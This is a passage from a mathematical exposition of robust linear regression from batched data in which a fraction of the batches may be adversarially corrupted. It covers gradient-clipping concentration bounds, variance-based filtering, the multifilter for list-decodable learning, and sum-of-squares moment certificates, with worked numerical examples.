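The average over the actual samples is harder to bound, since it has to be small for every $u$, including directions that depend on the data. Das and colleagues use a lemma of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, which implies that no small subset of the samples contributes much to the second moment in any direction. Suppose that $\varphi$ is a small fraction and $n|G|$ is at least of order $(d/\varphi)\log(d/\varphi)$. Then with high probability, every subset containing at most a fraction $\varphi$ of the good samples contributes at most order $\sqrt{C\varphi}$ to the average of $(x\cdot u)^2$ for every $u$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same bound under the true distribution for any event of probability $\varphi$.

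The proof of the lemma compares the average over all samples with what is left after removing the subset. A matrix Bernstein inequality shows that the full average exceeds $u^\top\Sigma u$ by at most order $\sqrt{C\varphi}$.

For the remaining part, fix $u$ and let $q$ be the level that $(x\cdot u)^2$ exceeds with probability $2\varphi$. With high probability, at least a fraction $\varphi$ of the samples have $(x\cdot u)^2>q$, so the largest fraction $\varphi$ of the values are all above $q$. Removing a fraction $\varphi$ of the samples reduces the sum of $(x\cdot u)^2$ the most when it removes these largest values. So whichever samples are removed, the rest contribute at least as much to the sum as the samples with $(x\cdot u)^2\le q$.

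The terms from those samples are bounded because Markov's inequality gives $q\le\sqrt{C/(2\varphi)}$. Their expected contribution is at least $u^\top\Sigma u-\sqrt{2C\varphi}$. Bernstein's inequality and a net over $u$ show that their actual contribution is nearly as large in every direction. Subtracting this contribution from the full average leaves a contribution of order at most $\sqrt{C\varphi}$ from the subset.

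The probability that $|x\cdot u|>\rho$ is at most $C/\rho^4$. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a count of independent events can exceed its expected value, and another net show that the fraction of good samples with $|x\cdot u|$ above a constant multiple of $\rho$ is at most $2C/\rho^4$ for every $u$. Applying the lemma with $\varphi=2C/\rho^4$ bounds the contribution of these samples by order $C/\rho^2$, the same order as for the true distribution. The whole remainder is therefore at most of order $C\kappa^2/\rho^2$.

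### Choosing ρ and collecting the terms

After dividing the bounded part by $n^2$ and adding the remainder, the left side of the theorem is at most a constant times

$$\frac{V}{n}+\frac{\kappa^2\rho^2}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{|G|}}+\frac{C\kappa^2}{\rho^2}.$$

A larger $\rho$ reduces the last term but increases the middle one. Das and colleagues choose $\rho^2=\mu\sqrt C\,n$. Since $\kappa^2\le\mu V$, the last term is then at most $\sqrt C\,V/n$, and the middle term is at most

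$$\mu^2\sqrt C\;V\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{|G|}} .$$

This is no more than $V/n$ if

$$|G|\;\ge\; C\mu^4n^2\ln(1/\delta),\qquad\text{with } \ln(1/\delta) \text{ of order } d\log(C_1dn).$$

Treating $C$ and $C_1$ as constants gives the requirement in the theorem. The middle term has a factor of $\mu$ from $\kappa^2$ and a factor of $\mu n$ from $\rho^2$, and the $n$ cancels the $1/n$ in front, leaving $\mu^2$. To reach the target $V/n$, the square root must be at most of order $1/(\mu^2n)$, which gives the factor $\mu^4n^2$ in the required number of batches. The remainder needs fewer batches, of order $\mu^2nd\log d$. The failure probability of $4/d^2$ is the sum of $1/d^2$ for the nets, $1/d^2$ for the noise at distant parameters and $2/d^2$ for the remainder.

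Das and colleagues write $\sqrt C/\rho^2$ instead of $C/\rho^2$ in the remainder, so their constant $c$ does not depend on $C$. Choosing $\rho^2=\mu Cn$ would keep $c$ independent of $C$ but require $C$ times as many batches.

### How much of the requirement is necessary

The factor $d$ in the lower bound on $|G|$ is necessary. Suppose $\Sigma=I$, $w=w^*$ and clipping has little effect. Each batch gradient then has squared length about $\sigma^2d/n$. If $u$ points along one of these gradients, that batch alone contributes about $\sigma^2d/(n|G|)$ to the left side. The theorem's bound at $w^*$ is $c\sigma^2/n$, so $|G|$ must be at least about $d/c$.

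No similar argument supports the $n^2$, so it is best regarded as an artefact of this proof unless someone proves a matching lower bound. It probably comes from the sub-Gaussian step, which uses the range of $Z_{bi}$ rather than its variance. The variance of $T_b$ is at most $nV$, but the proof replaces it with $n(2\kappa\rho)^2$, which can be $4\mu^2\sqrt C\,n$ times as large.

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same weakness in Hoeffding's inequality. A sum of variables that are nonzero only with a small probability $p$ becomes more concentrated as $p$ shrinks, but Hoeffding's bound stays the same because the range does not change. A form of Bernstein's inequality that uses the variance gives a tighter bound as $p$ shrinks. The terms $Z_{bi}$ are similar to these variables because they rarely come close to their maximum.

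By a rough calculation, the fourth moment of $T_b$ is of order $n^2V^2+n\kappa^2\rho^2V$, so the variance of $T_b^2$ is at most about $\mu^2n^2V^2$, whereas the proof allows for about $\mu^4n^4V^2$. A proof that used this smaller variance and separately controlled the rare large values of $T_b$ should need only about $\mu^2nd\log d$ batches, which is also the number needed for the remainder.

With $d=1000$, $n=100$ and $\mu=64/3$, the theorem requires about $1.4\times10^{13}$ good batches even if we ignore its constants, while the rough calculation gives $3\times10^8$. For the same $n$ and $\mu$, the theorem's total of $\mu^4n^3d\log d$ samples falls below $d^2$ only when $d$ exceeds about six trillion. The theorem therefore shows how the requirement grows with $d$ when $n$ and $\mu$ are fixed, but not that clipping saves data for models of ordinary size.

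In the regression algorithm, $\mu$ also depends on the noise, through the lower limit on $\kappa$. Since $\mu^4$ is proportional to $\kappa^8$, Das and colleagues require $|G|$ to be at least of order

$$d\,n^2\log d\,\left(\frac{C_p\sqrt{n\alpha}}{\log(2/\alpha)}\right)^{8/(p-1)} .$$

For $n=100$ and $\alpha=1/2$, the last factor is about 460,000 if we assume only that the noise has bounded variance ($p=2$), and about 1,400 if its fourth moment is that of a Gaussian. With $p=2$ the factor grows as $n^4$, so the number of batches in this bound grows as $n^6$.

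### The bound for average absolute residuals

The check on the threshold needs a similar theorem for $v_b$, the average absolute residual in batch $b$. Das and colleagues state that if $|G|$ is at least of order $n^2d\log d$, then with probability at least $1-4/d^2$, for all $w$,

$$\frac1{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}\big(v_b-\mathbb{E}\,|w\cdot x-y|\big)^2\;\le\; c\,\frac{\sigma^2+C\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]}{n}.$$

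The paper omits the proof because it resembles the previous one. The omitted proof has no clipping level, so $\mu$ does not appear, and no direction $u$ to cover with a net.

Their algorithm uses this bound with $(\mathbb{E}\,|w\cdot x-y|)^2$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[(w\cdot x-y)^2]$. Independent noise with mean zero cannot reduce the mean absolute residual below $\mathbb{E}\,|x\cdot(w-w^*)|$, which is at least $s/\sqrt{8C}$. Hence

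$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-y)^2\big]\;\le\; s^2+\sigma^2\;\le\; 8C\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,|w\cdot x-y|\big)^2+\sigma^2,$$

and the two versions differ only by factors that depend on $C$.

The stated probability is too high, however, if the noise is assumed only to have bounded variance. Let $N=n|G|$, and suppose the noise is $\pm\sigma\sqrt{dN}$ with probability $1/(dN)$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is $\sigma^2$. With probability about $1/d$, one of the good samples has nonzero noise. At $w=w^*$, that sample's batch has $v_b=\sigma\sqrt{dN}/n$ and contributes about $d\sigma^2/n$ to the left side of the inequality, while the right side is $c(1+C)\sigma^2/n$. For large $d$, the inequality therefore fails with probability about $1/d$, which is more than $4/d^2$.

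The algorithm can probably tolerate this, since a proof can count a good batch as adversarial if it contains noise larger than $\sigma\sqrt{Kn}$, for some large constant $K$. By Chebyshev's inequality, this affects at most about a $1/K$ fraction of the good batches, and the noise in the others is bounded. The theorem for clipped gradients does not have this problem, because a clipped residual is at most $\kappa$ however large the noise is.

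## Finding corrupted batches from excess covariance

The bound on the good batches is useful at a point $w$ where the gradients of all the batches average to zero, which is where an ordinary learner would stop. If $w$ is far from $w^*$, the good batches still have a nonzero average gradient, so the other batches must be cancelling it, and the difference between their gradients creates variance. If there is more variance than good batches can produce, some batches are corrupted, and we can look for them along the direction of largest variance.

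### How a wrong parameter creates variance

Let $u$ be the unit vector along the true mean gradient $\Sigma(w-w^*)$. Since the overall average is zero, the variance of the batch gradients along $u$ is the average of $(u\cdot g_b(w))^2$. Leaving the adversarial batches out of the sum can only lower it, and an average of squares is at least the square of the average, so

$$\frac1m\sum_{b}(u\cdot g_b(w))^2\;\ge\;\alpha\,\Big(\frac1{|G|}\sum_{b\in G}u\cdot g_b(w)\Big)^2\;\approx\;\alpha\,\|\Sigma(w-w^*)\|^2 .$$

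The last step uses the concentration of the good batches. The adversary cannot avoid this variance, whatever it puts in its own batches.

Take Gaussian features with $\Sigma=I$, $\alpha=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $\|w-w^*\|=2$. The forced variance along $u$ is $0.1\times 2^2=0.4$, while the gradient of a single good sample has variance $\sigma^2+2\|w-w^*\|^2=9$ in that direction. In the adversary's lowest-variance attack, each of its batches has a gradient of $-0.222$ along $u$, which cancels the good batches' mean of 2 in the average over all batches. With $n=1$, the variance over all batches is then about 1.3, so the corrupted data vary less than clean data would. With $n=1000$, the variance of the good batch gradients is only 0.009, and the forced variance is 44 times as large.

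Moving $w$ farther away does not expose the attack at $n=1$, because the variance of the good gradients grows as fast as the forced variance. Das and colleagues identify this as the reason why the argument fails for single samples. In this example, the forced variance exceeds the good variance when

$$\alpha\|w-w^*\|^2>\frac{\sigma^2+2\|w-w^*\|^2}{n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad (\alpha n-2)\,\|w-w^*\|^2>\sigma^2 .$$

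With $\alpha=0.1$, no error satisfies this condition if $n\le 20$. Errors above 0.35 satisfy it when $n=100$, and errors above 0.10 when $n=1000$. The batch size therefore has to exceed a multiple of $1/\alpha$. For larger batches, the smallest detectable error is about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha n}$.

### Filtering when most batches are good

Once the learner has found a direction with too much variance, it still has to decide which batches to distrust. If most batches are good, a filter can do this. The method goes back to *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). A simple version starts by giving every batch a weight $\beta_b=1$. Let $v$ be the known bound on the variance of the good batch gradients at the current $w$. The filter repeats these steps:

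1. Compute the weighted mean $\bar g$ of the batch gradients, the direction $u$ of largest weighted variance, and that variance $\lambda$.
2. If $\lambda\le 6v$, stop and return $\bar g$.
3. Otherwise give each batch the score $\tau_b=(u\cdot(g_b-\bar g))^2$ and multiply its weight by $1-\tau_b/\tau_{\max}$, where $\tau_{\max}$ is the largest score among batches that still have weight.

Each pass reduces at least one batch's weight to zero, so the filter stops after at most $m$ passes.

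Suppose $\sigma=1$, $n=100$ and $w=w^*$, so the good batch gradients have standard deviation 0.1, and suppose 100 of 1,000 batches are adversarial, with gradients at a distance of 1 from the true mean. The adversarial batches shift the average by 0.1 and raise the variance from 0.01 to 0.099. Each has a score of $0.9^2=0.81$, while the good batches average $0.01+0.1^2=0.02$. One pass therefore removes all the adversarial weight and about 2.5% of the good weight.

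Why do the bad batches always lose more? Weight falls in proportion to score, so we need to know how much of the total score belongs to good batches. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the current share of weight on bad batches, $v'$ the weighted variance of the good batches along $u$, and $D$ the distance along $u$ between the good mean and the overall mean. The good batches' share of the score is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon')(v'+D^2)}{\lambda}.$$

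A gap between the good mean and the overall mean also creates variance, because the mean of the bad batches must then lie on the other side of the overall mean. That variance is $D^2(1-\varepsilon')/\varepsilon'$, which cannot exceed $\lambda$. Substituting the resulting bound on $D^2$ gives a good share of at most $v'/\lambda+\varepsilon'$, which is at most one half if $\varepsilon'\le 1/4$ and $\lambda\ge 4v'$.

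The good batches never lose more total weight than the bad ones, which lose at most $\varepsilon m$. For $\varepsilon\le 1/4$, the good batches therefore keep at least two thirds of their weight, and $v'$ stays below $1.5v$, so the filter can use the threshold $6v$.

When the filter stops, the bound on $D$ holds in every direction, with $\lambda\le 6v$. The remaining bad batches therefore shift the mean by at most order $\sqrt{\varepsilon v}$. The good weight lost along the way adds an error of the same order, as the earlier argument about discarded good batches shows. Since $v$ is of order $(\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2)/n$, the error of the filtered gradient is at most

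$$A\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{n}}\;\big(\sigma+\|w-w^*\|\big)$$

for a constant $A$, apart from a random error that shrinks as the number of batches grows.

### From a filtered gradient to a fitted model

We can run the filter at every step of gradient descent and move $w$ against the filtered gradient instead of the plain average. This is robust gradient estimation, the approach of Prasad and colleagues in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018).

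Let $\Sigma=I$ and write $a=A\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$. A step of size $\eta$ with the exact gradient would multiply the distance to $w^*$ by $1-\eta$. With the filtered gradient, the new distance is at most

$$\big(1-\eta(1-a)\big)\,\|w-w^*\|+\eta\,a\,\sigma .$$

If $a\le 1/2$, the distance shrinks until it is about $2a\sigma$, which is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, the same order as the shift that no algorithm can rule out. The part of the gradient error that grows with $\|w-w^*\|$ doesn't prevent this, because it shrinks as $w$ approaches $w^*$.

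If $\Sigma$ has condition number $C_3$, a step along the exact gradient multiplies the distance by $1-\eta/C_3$ in the slowest direction. Then $a$ must be below about $1/(2C_3)$, and the final error is $C_3$ times as large. For single samples, this bound on $a$ is a condition on $\varepsilon C_3^2$, like the condition in the theorem for majority-good data that Das and colleagues adapt to batches.

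Sever filters less often, only after fitting the model to the current data with an ordinary training procedure. It computes every gradient at the fitted point, subtracts the mean, finds the direction of largest variance, and scores each sample by its squared component in that direction. It then draws a random cutoff between zero and the largest score and removes the samples above it, rather than changing weights. A sample's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score, so the argument above holds on average. Sever repeats these steps until the variance is small enough.

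Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a guarantee for Sever that covers general losses. Suppose the good gradients have variance at most $\sigma_0^2$ in every direction, and the training procedure finds points where the average gradient has length at most $\gamma$. Then with probability at least $9/10$, Sever returns a point where the average gradient of the good samples has length at most $\gamma+O(\sigma_0\sqrt\varepsilon)$. The proof allows any loss functions that satisfy these conditions, so each loss can be the average over a batch of $n$ samples, which replaces $\sigma_0$ by $\sigma_0/\sqrt n$ and again gives the rate $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$. In linear regression a small mean gradient implies a small error in $w$, but in a neural network it may not.

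### Why a good minority needs a list

The bound on the good batches' share of the score, $v'/\lambda+\varepsilon'$, is useless when $\varepsilon'=0.9$. In the example with $\alpha=0.1$ and $n=1000$, the good gradients are near 2 and the adversarial ones are at $-0.222$. The good batches score about 4 and the adversarial ones about 0.05, so the filter would delete the good batches.

No rule for choosing one side can work in general. With $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary can divide all the batches into ten equal groups and make each group follow the linear model exactly, with its own parameter. The learner then can't distinguish the true group from the other nine, but it can return all ten parameters. In *list-decodable learning*, the goal is a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right.

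Such a list is useful if the learner has a little trusted data. Das and colleagues suggest holding out a few samples from a source and choosing the parameter that fits them best. This also works if the ten groups are ten kinds of honest film viewer, because the right parameter for each viewer can be chosen using that viewer's own ratings. If every source supplies only one sample, none is left to hold out.

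### The multifilter

Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020) developed a filter for this case in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*. When the filter cannot identify the good side, it splits the data into two overlapping clusters and continues with both. The clusters are *soft*, meaning each is a set of weights $\beta_b$ between 0 and 1 rather than a set of batches.

The input is one number $z_b$ per batch, such as the component of its gradient along the direction of largest variance, and an upper bound $\theta$ on the variance of $z_b$ among the good batches. Das and colleagues call the multifilter only when the weighted variance of $z_b$ exceeds $c_3\log^2(2/\alpha)\,\theta$ for a fixed constant $c_3$. It then works as follows:

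1. Find the interval that leaves out a fraction $\alpha/8$ of the cluster's weight at each end.
2. If the variance inside the interval is at most half of the limit $c_3\log^2(2/\alpha)\,\theta$, the excess comes from batches outside the interval. Let $f_b$ be the squared distance of $z_b$ from the interval, multiply each weight by $1-f_b/f_{\max}$, and return this one cluster.
3. Otherwise find a centre $z$ and a radius $R$, and return two clusters, one with the batches that have $z_b\ge z-R$ and the other with those that have $z_b<z+R$.

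In the third step, $z$ and $R$ must satisfy two conditions. The squares of the new clusters' total weights must add up to at most the square of the old total, which keeps the number of clusters under control. Each new cluster must also leave out at least a fraction

$$\frac{48\,\theta\log_2(2/\alpha)}{R^2}$$

of the old weight. Das and colleagues omit $\theta$ from this formula, which is correct only if the $z_b$ have been rescaled to make $\theta=1$.

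The good batches do well in at least one of the two clusters. If their mean is at or above $z$, every value within $R$ of the mean is above $z-R$, and if their mean is below $z$, every such value is below $z+R$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the better cluster loses at most a fraction $2\theta/R^2$ of the good weight. The factor of 2 allows for good batches that have already lost up to a quarter of their weight. Comparing this with the formula above gives

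$$\frac{\text{good weight lost}}{\text{good weight}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{24\log_2(2/\alpha)}\cdot\frac{\text{total weight lost}}{\text{total weight}} .$$

The second step satisfies the same inequality. The good batches have at least $3\alpha/4$ of the weight, far more than the $\alpha/8$ that lies beyond each end of the interval, so their mean is in the interval or within a few multiples of $\sqrt\theta$ of it. The average of $f_b$ over good batches is then of order $\theta$, while the average over all batches must be of order $\theta\log^2(2/\alpha)$ to account for the excess variance.

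We also need to show that a suitable split exists. Suppose none does, and a small fraction $\gamma$ of the weight lies beyond some point above the median. Choose $R$ so that a cut at this point just meets the second condition. The first condition must then fail, so more than $\sqrt\gamma$ of the weight lies beyond a point $2R$ closer to the median. Repeating this argument, we reach the median in a few steps of rapidly decreasing length. The fraction of weight farther than $t$ from the median is therefore at most of order $\theta\log(2/\alpha)/t^2$.

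With tails like these, the variance inside the interval is at most of order

$$\theta\log(2/\alpha)\int_{\sqrt\theta}^{\sqrt\theta/\alpha}\frac{dt}{t}\;\le\;\theta\log^2(2/\alpha),$$

so the multifilter would have stopped at its second step. This is why it has to tolerate a factor of $\log^2(2/\alpha)$ more variance than good batches produce. An earlier multifilter for Gaussian data could use a short overlap between the clusters, because almost no good point lies far from the mean. With only a variance bound, Diakonikolas and colleagues need a wider overlap, and they adjust it to the amount of weight that the split removes.

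In the example, the excess variance is easy to see at $n=1000$, but with $\theta=0.009$ the second condition requires $R$ to be at least 4.3 to leave out the necessary tenth of the weight. The two groups are only 2.2 apart, so no split that meets this condition separates them. They become separable at about $n=15{,}000$. With $n=20{,}000$, $z=0.89$ and $R=1.05$, one cluster contains the good batches and the other contains the adversarial batches and almost no weight from good ones. Minimizing the loss again on the first cluster moves $w$ close to $w^*$.

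### The regression algorithm step by step

Das and colleagues apply the multifilter to batch gradients. Their algorithm keeps a list of clusters to process, which starts with one cluster in which every batch has weight 1. It takes a cluster from the list and does the following:

1. Run FindClippingParameter on the cluster to obtain a threshold $\kappa$ and a point $w$ where the weighted average clipped gradient is nearly zero.
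2. Compute each batch's average absolute residual $v_b$ at $w$. If the $v_b$ vary too much for good batches, run the multifilter on them.
3. Otherwise, find a direction $u$ in which the clipped batch gradients have at least half of their largest variance. Compute the limit
$$\theta_2=\frac{c_4}{n}\Big(\sigma^2+16C^2(\bar v+\sigma)^2\Big),$$
where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of $v_b$ and $c_4$ is the constant from the concentration theorem. If the variance along $u$ exceeds $c_3\log^2(2/\alpha)\,\theta_2$, run the multifilter on the components $u\cdot g_b(w,\kappa)$.
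4. If neither check finds too much variance, add $w$ to the output.

The algorithm adds each new cluster to the list if its total weight is at least $\alpha m/2$, and drops it otherwise. It stops when no clusters are left.

If a cluster has kept three quarters of the good weight and passes the residual check, the limit $\theta_2$ is at least the variance good batches can have, so the multifilter's guarantee applies. The limit exceeds that variance by at most a factor that depends on $C$.

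### Why one cluster keeps the good batches

The clusters form a tree, in which each call to the multifilter creates one or two branches. Starting from the full data, follow the branch that satisfies the inequality for good weight at each call. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of the total weight lost at step $i$ and $q_i$ the fraction of the good weight. Since $p_i\le-\ln(1-p_i)$, and the product of the factors $1-p_i$ is the share of the total weight that remains,

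$$\sum_i q_i\;\le\;\frac{1}{24\log_2(2/\alpha)}\sum_i p_i\;\le\;\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{24\log_2(2/\alpha)}=\frac{\ln 2}{24}\approx 0.03 .$$

The second inequality holds because the good batches alone have a remaining weight of at least $\alpha m/2$. So the cluster at the end of this branch has lost at most about 3% of the good weight. Diakonikolas and colleagues use a cruder count, based on how often the total weight can halve, and bound the loss by a quarter, which is enough for the next call to the multifilter and the rest of the proof.

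The learner does not know which branch this is, so it follows them all. Their number stays limited because the squares of the total weights never add up to more than they did at the start, which was $m^2$. Every cluster in the output has weight at least $\alpha m/2$, so if there are $K$ of them,

$$K\Big(\frac{\alpha m}{2}\Big)^2\le m^2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad K\le\frac{4}{\alpha^2}.$$

For $\alpha=0.1$, the list has at most 400 entries. Each call reduces at least one batch's weight to zero, so no branch is longer than $m$ steps, and the algorithm makes $O(m/\alpha^2)$ calls.

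For mean estimation, Diakonikolas and colleagues shorten the list to order $1/\alpha$ by keeping only answers that are far apart. Two distant means must come from clusters that share very little weight, so the data has room for only about $1/\alpha$ such clusters. This argument does not directly extend to regression, because an adversarial batch with $x=0$ in every sample has a zero gradient at every $w$ and can belong fully to many clusters.

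### The guarantee and its proof

Theorem 5.1 of Das and colleagues holds for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, under the assumptions on the good data from the first section. It requires batches of size

$$n\;\ge\;\text{const}\cdot\frac{C_3^2\,C^2\log^2(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

and enough good batches for the clipped gradients to concentrate, which means order $d\,n^2\log d$ times the factor for the noise tails in the previous section. The algorithm then runs in polynomial time and returns a list of at most $4/\alpha^2$ parameters. With probability at least $1-4/d^2$, at least one of them satisfies

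$$\|w-w^*\|\;\le\;\text{const}\cdot\frac{C_3\,C\,\log(2/\alpha)}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}\;\sigma .$$

The stated probability is slightly too high even by the paper's own results, because the proof needs both concentration bounds to hold, and the paper's corollary gives a probability of $1-8/d^2$ for the two together.

To prove the error bound, take the output $w$ of the cluster that kept the good batches. It passed the gradient check, so the variance of its clipped gradients is at most

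$$\frac{c_5\,C^2\log^2(2/\alpha)\,\big(\sigma^2+\|w-w^*\|^2\big)}{n}$$

in every direction, for a constant $c_5$. Now suppose, for contradiction, that $\|w-w^*\|$ is much larger than the theorem allows.

At least half of the good batches have weight $1/2$ or more. Call this set $G'$. Clipping preserves most of the mean gradient, and the average over any half of the good batches is accurate, so the mean clipped gradient over $G'$ has length at least

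$$\frac{\|w-w^*\|}{2C_3}-B\,\sigma\,\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}$$

for a constant $B$. The weighted average over the whole cluster is nearly zero, with length at most $\log(2/\alpha)\,\sigma/(8\sqrt{n\alpha})$. If $\|w-w^*\|$ is as large as we supposed, the noise terms together are at most half of the first term, so the two averages are at least $\|w-w^*\|/(4C_3)$ apart.

This gap forces variance, as in the argument at the start. The set $G'$ contains at least $\alpha m/2$ batches of weight at least $1/2$, so it has at least a quarter of $\alpha m$ in weight. The variance in some direction is therefore at least

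$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\left(\frac{\|w-w^*\|}{4C_3}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\,\|w-w^*\|^2}{64\,C_3^2}.$$

The gradient check's upper bound on the variance has one term with $\|w-w^*\|^2$ and one with $\sigma^2$. The condition on $n$ makes the first term less than half of the forced variance. If $\|w-w^*\|$ exceeded a large enough multiple of $C_3C\log(2/\alpha)\,\sigma/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, the second term would also be less than half, and the variance would exceed its upper bound. So $\|w-w^*\|$ is at most that multiple.

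Ignoring constants, the error bound is about $0.3\sigma$ for $\alpha=0.1$ and $n=1000$. Its dependence on $\alpha$ is close to that of mean estimation, where the best possible error for a list of this kind is of order $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$ for single samples. The multifilter achieves this error up to a factor of $\log(1/\alpha)$. Averaging over a batch of $n$ samples divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$.

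The theorem also applies when most batches are good, but it is a poor choice in that case. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, its error bound stays at order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, while the bound for an ordinary filter falls as $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$. With 1% corruption, the ordinary filter's bound is about a tenth as large, ignoring constants. The ordinary filter also produces a single answer.

### What the learner must know in advance

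The algorithm takes $\alpha$, $\sigma$, $C$, $p$ and $C_p$ as inputs, but not $C_3$, which appears only in the analysis. The inputs all describe the good batches, so a learner who does not know which batches are good cannot measure these values directly.

Choosing $\alpha$ too low is safe, because the theorem only requires that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the batches are good, but it leads to a longer list, a larger error and a larger required batch size. For example, using 0.05 when the true value is 0.1 raises the limit on the list's length from 400 to 1,600 and the error bound by a factor of about 1.7. If $\alpha$ is more than twice the true value, the algorithm can fail, because a cluster containing exactly the good batches weighs less than $\alpha m/2$ and the algorithm discards it.

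The values of $\sigma$, $C$ and $C_p$ are upper bounds, so overestimates keep the guarantee valid but weaken it. The error bound grows in proportion to $\sigma$ and $C$, and higher clipping thresholds require more batches. If the values of $\sigma$, $C$ and $C_p$ are too low, the multifilter may treat the natural variance of good batches as a sign of corruption. The multifilter's inequality then no longer holds, and every branch may lose the good batches.

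The harm from underestimating $\sigma$ depends on the noise. The limit $\theta_2$ and the threshold $\kappa$ also depend on the average absolute residual, which includes the real noise. For Gaussian noise, the mean absolute value is 0.8 standard deviations, so the residual term corrects much of the mistake. But for the rare errors of $\pm316$ from earlier, the standard deviation is 1 and the mean absolute value is only 0.003, so the algorithm has to rely on the $\sigma$ it is given. Choosing $p$ too high is similarly risky, because it assumes lighter tails and can lower $\kappa$ until clipping removes part of the signal.

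If $\sigma$ is uncertain, the learner can run the algorithm with several guesses, each twice the one before, and merge the lists. If the guesses cover the right range, one of them lies between $\sigma$ and $2\sigma$, and that run gives nearly the full guarantee. The merged list is longer, but the learner can still use a few trusted samples to pick out a good entry. In the majority-good case, the learner needs a single answer, so it must choose the variance limit $v$ more carefully. The filter keeps removing good batches if $v$ is too low. Setting $v$ too high by a factor of 4 doubles the shift that an adversary can hide.

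## How small and how few the good batches can be

When good batches are a minority, Das and colleagues' algorithm needs batches of order $1/\alpha$ samples. A film site that can trust only one viewer in a hundred would therefore need at least a hundred ratings from each viewer, and few viewers give that many. Two later methods work with smaller batches, but their assumptions are stronger in some respects.

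### Why variance alone needs n of order 1/α

When $\Sigma=I$ and there is no label noise, good batch gradients can have a variance of order $D^2/n$, where $D=\|w-w^*\|$. The mean of a cluster that passes a variance filter can therefore still be about $D/\sqrt{n\alpha}$ away from the mean of its good batches. Each round of an iterative algorithm then turns an error of $D$ into an error of about $D/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, which is smaller only if $n$ exceeds a constant multiple of $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha=0.01$ and we ignore constant factors, a round halves the error bound when $n=400$ and doubles it when $n=25$.

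Variance is a weak test for a small group of batches far from the mean. If 1% of the batches lie 10 standard deviations away, they contribute $0.01\times10^2=1$ to the variance in standard units, which a filter with a loose threshold will accept. But they contribute $0.01\times10^4=100$ to the fourth moment, which is only 3 for a Gaussian.

More generally, suppose that the $2k$-th moment of a cluster in standard units is at most $M$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the cluster lies at distance $t$, it contributes $\alpha t^{2k}$ to the moment, so $t\le(M/\alpha)^{1/(2k)}$. For $\alpha=0.01$, the factor $\alpha^{-1/(2k)}$ is 10 for $k=1$ (the variance), 3.2 for $k=2$ and 1.6 for $k=5$.

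### The moments of a batch average

In their 2025 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues use this idea for batch regression. They need to know that averaging shrinks the higher moments as well as the variance, which is the content of the *Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality*. If $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are independent copies of a variable with mean zero and $\mathbb{E}[Y_i^{2k}]\le M$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nY_i\Big)^{2k}\right]\;\le\;\Big(\frac{2k}{n}\Big)^{k}M .$$

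The $2k$-th root of the left side measures the size of a typical large deviation, and it falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as the standard deviation does.

The proof is a counting argument. For $2k=4$, expanding $(\sum_iY_i)^4$ gives $n^4$ products of four factors. Any product in which some $Y_i$ appears exactly once has expected value zero. The remaining products are the $n$ terms $Y_i^4$ and the $3n(n-1)$ terms of the form $Y_i^2Y_j^2$. For $n=100$, that leaves 29,800 products out of 100 million. Each has expected value at most $M$, so the fourth moment of the average is at most $3M/n^2$. For general $k$, each remaining product contains at most $k$ different variables, so the number of such products grows as $n^k$ instead of $n^{2k}$.

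### Sum-of-squares certificates

An algorithm that looks for clusters with small moments has to check the moments in every direction $u$. For the variance, this takes one eigenvalue computation. For the fourth moment, the algorithm has to maximize a degree-four polynomial over all unit vectors, and no efficient method is known for that in general.

A *sum-of-squares (SoS) certificate* is an algebraic identity that proves such a bound for all $u$ at once. Suppose that $x$ takes the four values $(\pm\sqrt2,0)$ and $(0,\pm\sqrt2)$ with equal probability. Then $\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot u)^4]=2(u_1^4+u_2^4)$, and whenever $u_1^2+u_2^2=1$,

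$$2-\mathbb{E}[(x\cdot u)^4]=(2u_1u_2)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so the fourth moment is at most 2 in every direction. A computer can use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization, to search for identities of a fixed degree in time polynomial in $d$. The exponent grows with the degree.

Some true inequalities have no low-degree sum-of-squares (SoS) proof, so the algorithm needs good batches whose moment bounds come with certificates. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume certificates, with a bound $Q$, for the moments of the features up to order $4k$. Strongly log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, satisfy this assumption. To carry the certificates over to batch averages, the researchers give what they believe is the first SoS proof of the Marcinkiewicz–Zygmund inequality. The counting argument adapts well to SoS because its remaining steps follow from sums of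 squares. For example, $Y_1^2Y_2^2\le(Y_1^4+Y_2^4)/2$ holds because the right side minus the left is $(Y_1^2-Y_2^2)^2/2$.

### Re-centring the labels

When $\Sigma=I$, the expected value of $yx$ is $w^*$, so each good batch provides a noisy estimate of $w^*$ by averaging $yx$ over its samples. An SoS algorithm by Kothari and Steinhardt takes the averages from all batches and returns a list of order $1/\alpha$ vectors. At least one of them lies within order

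$$\frac{k\,Q^{1/(2k)}\,\alpha^{-3/k}}{\sqrt n}\,\big(\|w^*\|+\sigma\big)$$

of $w^*$. If $n$ is large enough and $\|w^*\|$ is well above $\sigma$, this distance is less than $\|w^*\|/2$.

To improve a candidate $\hat w$, the algorithm replaces every label $y$ by

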